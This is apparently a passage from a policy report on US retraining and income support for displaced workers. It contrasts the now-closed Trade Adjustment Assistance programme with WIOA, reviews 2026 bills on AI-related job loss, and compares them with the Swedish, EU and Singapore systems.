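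The other studies apply less directly. TAA served mainly factory workers, and Hyman's sample best represents those at stand-alone plants in rural areas. A packer whose warehouse is the main employer in a small town is in a similar position and might gain most from training that leads to a job elsewhere. Sector programmes suit cashiers better because they target low-wage workers, provided the cashiers can pass the screening and have a programme nearby.

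## Who is entitled to retraining, and who is left out

Until July 2022, the help a laid-off American worker could claim depended on why the job had disappeared. A worker who lost a job to foreign competition could get up to two and a half years of income while retraining. One who lost a job to automation usually got about six months of unemployment benefit and perhaps a small voucher for a course. Workers laid off since then get only the smaller package in either case.

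### Two packers

Suppose Ann and Ben were both 52 and earned $800 a week as packers until their employers laid them off in 2016. Ann worked at a textile mill that closed after its customers switched to imported towels. Ben worked at a warehouse that bought packing machines.

A laid-off mill worker could get help from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) if the Labor Department approved a petition for her mill. The test was whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). Approval covered all the workers in the group.

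Both packers first drew state unemployment insurance, which typically lasts up to 26 weeks. Suppose it paid $400 a week, half their old wage. Ben's payments stopped after 26 weeks. Ann could keep receiving $400 a week from TAA while she trained, for up to 130 weeks including her unemployment insurance, though the final 13 weeks were available only if she needed them to finish the course.

| | Ann (imports), 2016 | Ben (machine), 2016 | Either of them, December 2026 |
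|---|---|---|---|
| Income during a two-year course | $41,600 | $10,400 | $10,400 |
| Money for the course | About $13,000 on average | About $2,500, if a caseworker agrees | About $2,500, if a caseworker agrees |
| Top-up after taking a worse-paid job | Up to $10,000 over two years | None | None |
| TAA's tax credit for health insurance | 72.5% of the premium | None | None |

The top-up paid workers aged 50 and over who went back to work at lower pay half the difference between their old and new wages. If Ann had taken a job at $600 a week, she would have earned $10,400 a year less than before, and the programme would have paid her $5,200 a year until she reached the limit.

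Ben could ask a public job centre for training under WIOA, the main federal training law. Its dislocated worker programme accepts laid-off workers who are unlikely to return to their old line of work, whatever the cause of the layoff. But Ben had no right to a course. A caseworker had to approve it, and Ben needed another source of income for the 78 weeks after his unemployment benefit ended.

Ann was treated better for political reasons. President Kennedy proposed the programme alongside lower tariffs and argued that people injured by foreign competition should not bear its full cost. The government had chosen to lower tariffs, whereas a private company had chosen to buy Ben's packing machine. That distinction is weaker for toll collectors, because a public agency decided to replace them.

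The distinction between job losses caused by trade and those caused by automation was also hard to apply. A mill may buy machines because cheap imports have forced down its prices, and then both imports and machines cause the layoffs. From 2015 to mid-2021, Trade Adjustment Assistance also covered service workers whose jobs moved abroad. A clerk who checked photographs of number plates for a private contractor might have qualified if the contractor had moved the work to the Philippines, but not if software had replaced the clerk.

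### How TAA closed

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) nearly collapsed several times before 2022. According to Equitable Growth, the government received 26 applications in the program's first six years, from 1962, and approved none. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and the government certified 1.3 million workers as eligible between 1975 and 1981. Approval rates then fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years, as the Reagan administration took a harder line. After Congress expanded the program again in 2009, certifications reached about 280,000 in 2010, the most in any year since 1980.

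Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) has served more than 5 million workers since 1974 and used to certify over 100,000 a year, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). About 1.1 million long-serving workers lose their jobs each year at the 2023–2025 rate, so TAA at its usual size would have covered roughly one in eleven. Fewer would have trained, since only about half of participants received training in 2021. That year, 11 percent received the wage top-up.

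A 2015 law closed the programme in two steps. From July 2021, it excluded new petitions from service workers and from most production workers whose jobs had moved to countries without an American free trade agreement, such as China. On 1 July 2022, the department had to stop investigating and certifying petitions altogether.

The second step also cut off workers the department had already approved but whose employers had not yet laid them off. The department lists seven large groups of these workers, about 6,100 people in all, including 1,925 at the appliance maker Electrolux in Tennessee and 1,400 at Fiat Chrysler in Illinois.

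Workers who were certified and left their jobs by 30 June 2022 may still be eligible, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Few probably have much left to claim, since someone who lost a job on that date and drew the full 130 weeks without a break would have finished in December 2024.

People kept applying anyway, and in March 2025 the department held 1,147 petitions, covering 192,296 workers, that it could not investigate. They came from far beyond the factories that the programme mostly served. One covered 5,000 workers at the pharmacy company CVS in Indiana, another covered 1,906 at the department store Macy's in California, and others came from Amazon, FedEx and UPS sites. The worker counts are the petitioners' own estimates. Many of the petitions would probably have failed, since the list doesn't show that imports or offshoring caused any job losses.

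The House passed bills containing an extension in November 2021 and February 2022, but neither extension became law. Representative Linda Sánchez introduced the latest attempt on 4 March 2026. LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists 29 sponsors, all Democrats, and no House action since the bill went to the Ways and Means Committee that day. The Trump administration has proposed ending what remains of the programme. Reviving TAA on its old terms would restore Ann's package but would not help Ben.

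### How far WIOA's money goes

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was funded through mandatory spending, which Congress doesn't have to decide each year. Funding under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) depends on annual appropriations, and a local office that has spent its allocation can turn people away.

Congress gave states about $1.1 billion for WIOA's dislocated worker grants in fiscal year 2024. That is around $1,000 for each worker displaced in a typical recent year after at least three years in the job, or about $450 for each displaced worker regardless of tenure. At $2,500 a voucher, the whole sum would train 440,000 people. The real number is far lower, because the money also pays for job centres and counsellors, and few WIOA participants receive training.

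More training vouchers might not be the best use of extra funding. *Opportunities and Obstacles* (2024), an analysis by the anti-poverty group CLASP of a bill to amend WIOA, argues that much publicly funded training doesn't lead to good jobs and that training providers face little accountability for results. It would prioritise apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and partnerships with employers.

### People no programme reaches

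Ben at least had a layoff to point to. Many of the losses in shops, utilities and warehouses happened without one.

No programme treats people as displaced when an employer automates instead of hiring them. Unemployment insurance is based on earnings in a recent year or so, and a school-leaver who would once have started as a meter reader may have none. TAA required a layoff or the threat of one. If Amazon avoids hiring 160,000 people, none of them will be able to show that they would have got a job there. They can use job centres like any other job seeker, and those with low incomes have priority for WIOA's training money.

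Contractors are in a similar position. Ride-hailing platforms generally don't pay unemployment insurance contributions for their drivers, so a driver who quits because robotaxis have taken the best trips usually can't claim benefits. WIOA counts some formerly self-employed people as dislocated workers if the local economy put them out of work, but a driver who keeps driving for less money isn't unemployed and gets nothing. Congress extended unemployment benefits to the self-employed during the pandemic, but that programme ended in September 2021.

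When jobs shrink through attrition, workers who quit can also be left out, because states generally refuse unemployment benefits to people who leave without what the state considers good cause. A cashier who leaves because the shop cut her hours may have to argue that the cut was severe enough. If she stays, she may qualify for partial benefits, though some states pay very little to people who still have part-time work.

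Private agreements fill some of these gaps, but only for particular groups. Massachusetts paid into an education fund for its toll collectors, and West Coast dockworkers have a pay guarantee that excludes the casual workers who are most likely to lose shifts. According to Brookings, state legislatures have begun to consider their own rules, including a "right to retraining".

### Wyden's bill: longer and higher unemployment benefits

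On 23 October 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, and three Democratic co-sponsors released a draft of the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which builds on unemployment insurance instead of reviving TAA. The bill would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by January 2028. Benefits would have to replace at least 75 percent of a worker's earnings in their best recent quarter. States could cap benefits, but the cap could be no lower than two-thirds of the state's average wage.

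Under those rules, Ben would get $600 a week instead of $400, or $15,600 over 26 weeks instead of $10,400. The bill would also create "transition wages" for displaced people who retrain. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that these could extend support by up to 26 weeks, and cites a Roll Call report that retraining workers could get income support for up to two years. If Ben received 26 more weeks at the same rate, he would get $31,200 over a year, still less than Ann could have drawn during her course.

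The draft bill would do more for people whose hours an employer has cut. A cashier on the median wage of $15.81 an hour would see her weekly pay fall from $553 to $316 if her shop cut her hours from 35 to 20. Her full weekly benefit would be 75 percent of $553, or $415. The bill would require states to ignore earnings equal to a third of her full benefit, or $138, when calculating a partial benefit. If her state then deducted the other $178 of her earnings from the $415, she would receive $237, bringing her total weekly income back to $553.

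A 75 percent benefit and a one-third allowance add up to the old wage for anyone whose part-time pay lies between the allowance and the full benefit. The cashier would have to keep looking for more hours, and the payments would eventually run out, but this provision would cover the losses from kiosks that occupation counts miss.

The proposed jobseeker's allowance would cover people outside the ordinary system, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The 2025 bill on which this one builds would also open its allowance to people entering the labour force for the first time, according to a summary published by Senator Bennet (2025). If the new bill keeps that rule, school-leavers, who currently have nothing to claim, would qualify. A ride-hailing driver who is still working but earning less probably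 could not claim the allowance.

The transition wages share a weakness with TAA, since eligibility may depend on what caused the layoff. Wyden's announcement describes them as help for workers displaced by AI, while Blake describes them as help for people displaced by technological change. The difference matters in almost every case described so far, because toll transponders, self-checkout scales and most conveyor systems don't rely on AI. If the final rules require proof that AI caused the layoff, officials will have to draw a line much like the one between Ann and Ben. This line may be harder to draw, because imports at least leave customs records.

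The longest benefits would also depend on national or state unemployment, and could last 52 weeks once the rate reached 8.5 percent. This trigger would help workers in a recession but not when one employer automates, because a turnpike that lays off 492 people barely changes a state's unemployment rate.

### Kelly's bill: a fund paid for by technology companies

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would tax technology companies to finance an "AI Horizon Fund". The taxes would apply to digital advertising, the use of AI and the excess profits of AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, to be repaid to the Treasury over time. By comparison, TAA's budget in its last year was $540 million before automatic cuts.

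The fund would pay for grants, support for small businesses and better unemployment benefits, which would be at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks, as in Wyden's bill. The grants would offer paid routes into jobs that depend on physical presence, judgement and personal relationships. Such jobs are growing, but most of them are in care work, where low pay is a bigger obstacle than lack of training.

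Teamsters president Sean O'Brien and former Bureau of Labor Statistics head Erika McEntarfer have endorsed Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The bill had no co-sponsors the day after he introduced it, and his office did not answer Roll Call's question about how much the bill's taxes would raise.

Taxing AI companies fits some kinds of displacement better than others. Google would presumably pay, and its sister company Waymo runs robotaxis that take trips from drivers. A company that makes toll gantries or self-checkout machines might pay nothing, even though its products have removed far more jobs so far. This matters less if the fund's benefits go to anyone who loses a job, as they would under the unemployment provisions.

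### Bills to count the jobs lost to AI

Several other bills would collect information first, and these have more support from both parties.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley (R), Warner (D) | Make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs | Introduced November 2025 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Banks (R), Hickenlooper (D) | Add AI questions to federal surveys; make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Introduced December 2025; sponsors promoted it at a July 2026 hearing |
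| Workforce Transparency Act | Warner (D) | Let companies share AI workforce data voluntarily | In a Senate committee |
| National Workforce Transition Fund Act | Warner (D) | Set up a national board to support training as AI spreads | Introduced July 2026 |

Supply Chain Dive reported the first of these, the American Action Forum tracks the Workforce Transparency Act, and the last appears in the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*. In June, a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft AI law that would also affect how employers handle layoffs, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*.

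Layoff reports would miss most of the change. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, testified at the July hearing that data on young workers in the fields most exposed to AI look "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs" (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026). She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out.

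An employer may also blame AI for its layoffs to look modern, or avoid mentioning AI to escape criticism. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief from an AI governance research centre, counts six bills introduced in the year to March 2026 and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

Palagashvili's own suggestion seems more useful. Employers already report each worker's wages to the state, and she would have them report the worker's occupation too. Researchers could then see the number of cashiers at a supermarket fall from one quarter to the next, whether or not the shop laid anyone off. They could also follow the people who left, as they can with the Dutch records. The wage reports still wouldn't show who never got hired, but researchers could see within months if fewer young people were starting in an occupation.

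Congress will probably pass none of these bills this year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law by then. Blake notes that Wyden's bill was already unlikely to succeed in a Finance Committee with a Republican majority.

### The case against new programmes

Sceptics doubt that displacement is large enough to justify a new system. Palagashvili told senators that early evidence does not show broad job losses from AI. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) argues that the effects will be uneven, so policies should be targeted and adaptable, not sweeping. *Democrats pivot on AI*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, objects that an earlier version of Kelly's plan had too few details to judge what it would do. The weak record of ordinary retraining is another reason for caution.

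Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) accepts that nobody knows how fast or how far AI will displace workers, but argues that this is no excuse for failing to help them now. Its March paper argues for faster aid by pointing to TAA, which took seven years to approve its first petition. The long approval process meant that aid often did not arrive when workers needed it. The March paper also recommends that future aid match the size of the disruption and leave workers a choice about what to do next.

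GovAI's brief warns that overreacting could waste money and underpreparing could leave workers without support. These risks vary by proposal. Extra weeks of benefits that begin at 8.5 percent unemployment cost little if unemployment never reaches that level. A $30 billion fund with its own council and grant programmes costs money from the start and would be hard to redirect. Higher benefits for everyone fall between the two, since states would also pay them after every ordinary layoff.

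The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* proposes reducing the harm of losing a job for any reason. That is the strongest design for the workers in these cases because no investigator has to decide whether imports, robots or AI caused the job loss, and it would have treated Ann and Ben alike from the first week. Its drawback is the cost of also paying people who would have found a new job quickly without help.

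### Sweden, the EU and Singapore

Other governments have already dropped the question of what caused the layoff, though they replaced it with different conditions.

| | Who pays | Who qualifies | When help starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish transition bodies | Employers, as a share of payroll; the state for study support | Workers who lose their jobs to cutbacks, after about a year's employment | Usually when the employer gives notice |
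| EU Globalisation Adjustment Fund | The EU pays at least 60 percent, the member state the rest | Groups of at least 200, in most cases | After the layoffs, once a government has applied |
| Singapore's SkillsFuture | The state | Citizens aged 25 and over, with more from 40 | At any time, including while still employed |

In Sweden, employers and unions jointly run transition bodies under collective agreements. The body for salaried staff in private companies dates from 1974, and blue-collar workers got theirs in 2004. Each assigns laid-off workers an adviser and can pay for courses. Help usually begins during the notice period, which by law lasts up to six months for long-serving staff, so a worker may find a new job before the old one ends.

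A Swedish reform in October 2022 created a state-run service for people whose employers have no collective agreement, and public study support for people in mid-career. The study grant replaces up to 80 percent of lost pay, subject to a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. Applicants must have worked for at least eight years, but they don't have to lose their jobs first. A 50-year-old cashier could therefore retrain before her shop installs kiosks. School-leavers don't qualify, and self-employed drivers have a harder time qualifying than employees.

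The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund began in 2007 and, like TAA, originally helped only people who lost work through changes in world trade. Since 2021 it has covered large restructurings of any kind, including automation. Governments apply on behalf of the workers. The usual threshold is 200 redundancies in four months at one company and its suppliers, down from 500 under the previous rules.

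Pennsylvania's 492 toll collectors would have passed that size test, but the hundred or so Massachusetts collectors who lost their jobs would not have, and neither would a supermarket chain that shrinks by not replacing workers who leave. The fund is also slow, because the European Parliament and the member states must approve each case. Governments can start helping workers before approval and claim the money back, but they bear the cost if the EU refuses.

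Singapore gives money to individuals largely regardless of what has happened to their jobs. At 25, every citizen gets S$500 for approved courses, and in May 2024 the government added S$4,000 for those aged 40 and over. Since 2025, citizens over 40 who study full-time can also draw half their previous income, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years. People who lose a job involuntarily can claim up to S$6,000 over six months if they earned S$5,000 a month or less.

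Of these systems, Singapore's reaches the most people whom American programmes miss. A self-employed taxi driver gets the same course credit as an employee, and so does someone who never got a warehouse job. But the system leaves out most of the country's large foreign workforce, and young people have to wait until they are 25 for the first S$500. That buys a short course at most, so for anyone under 40 the entitlement is broad but small.
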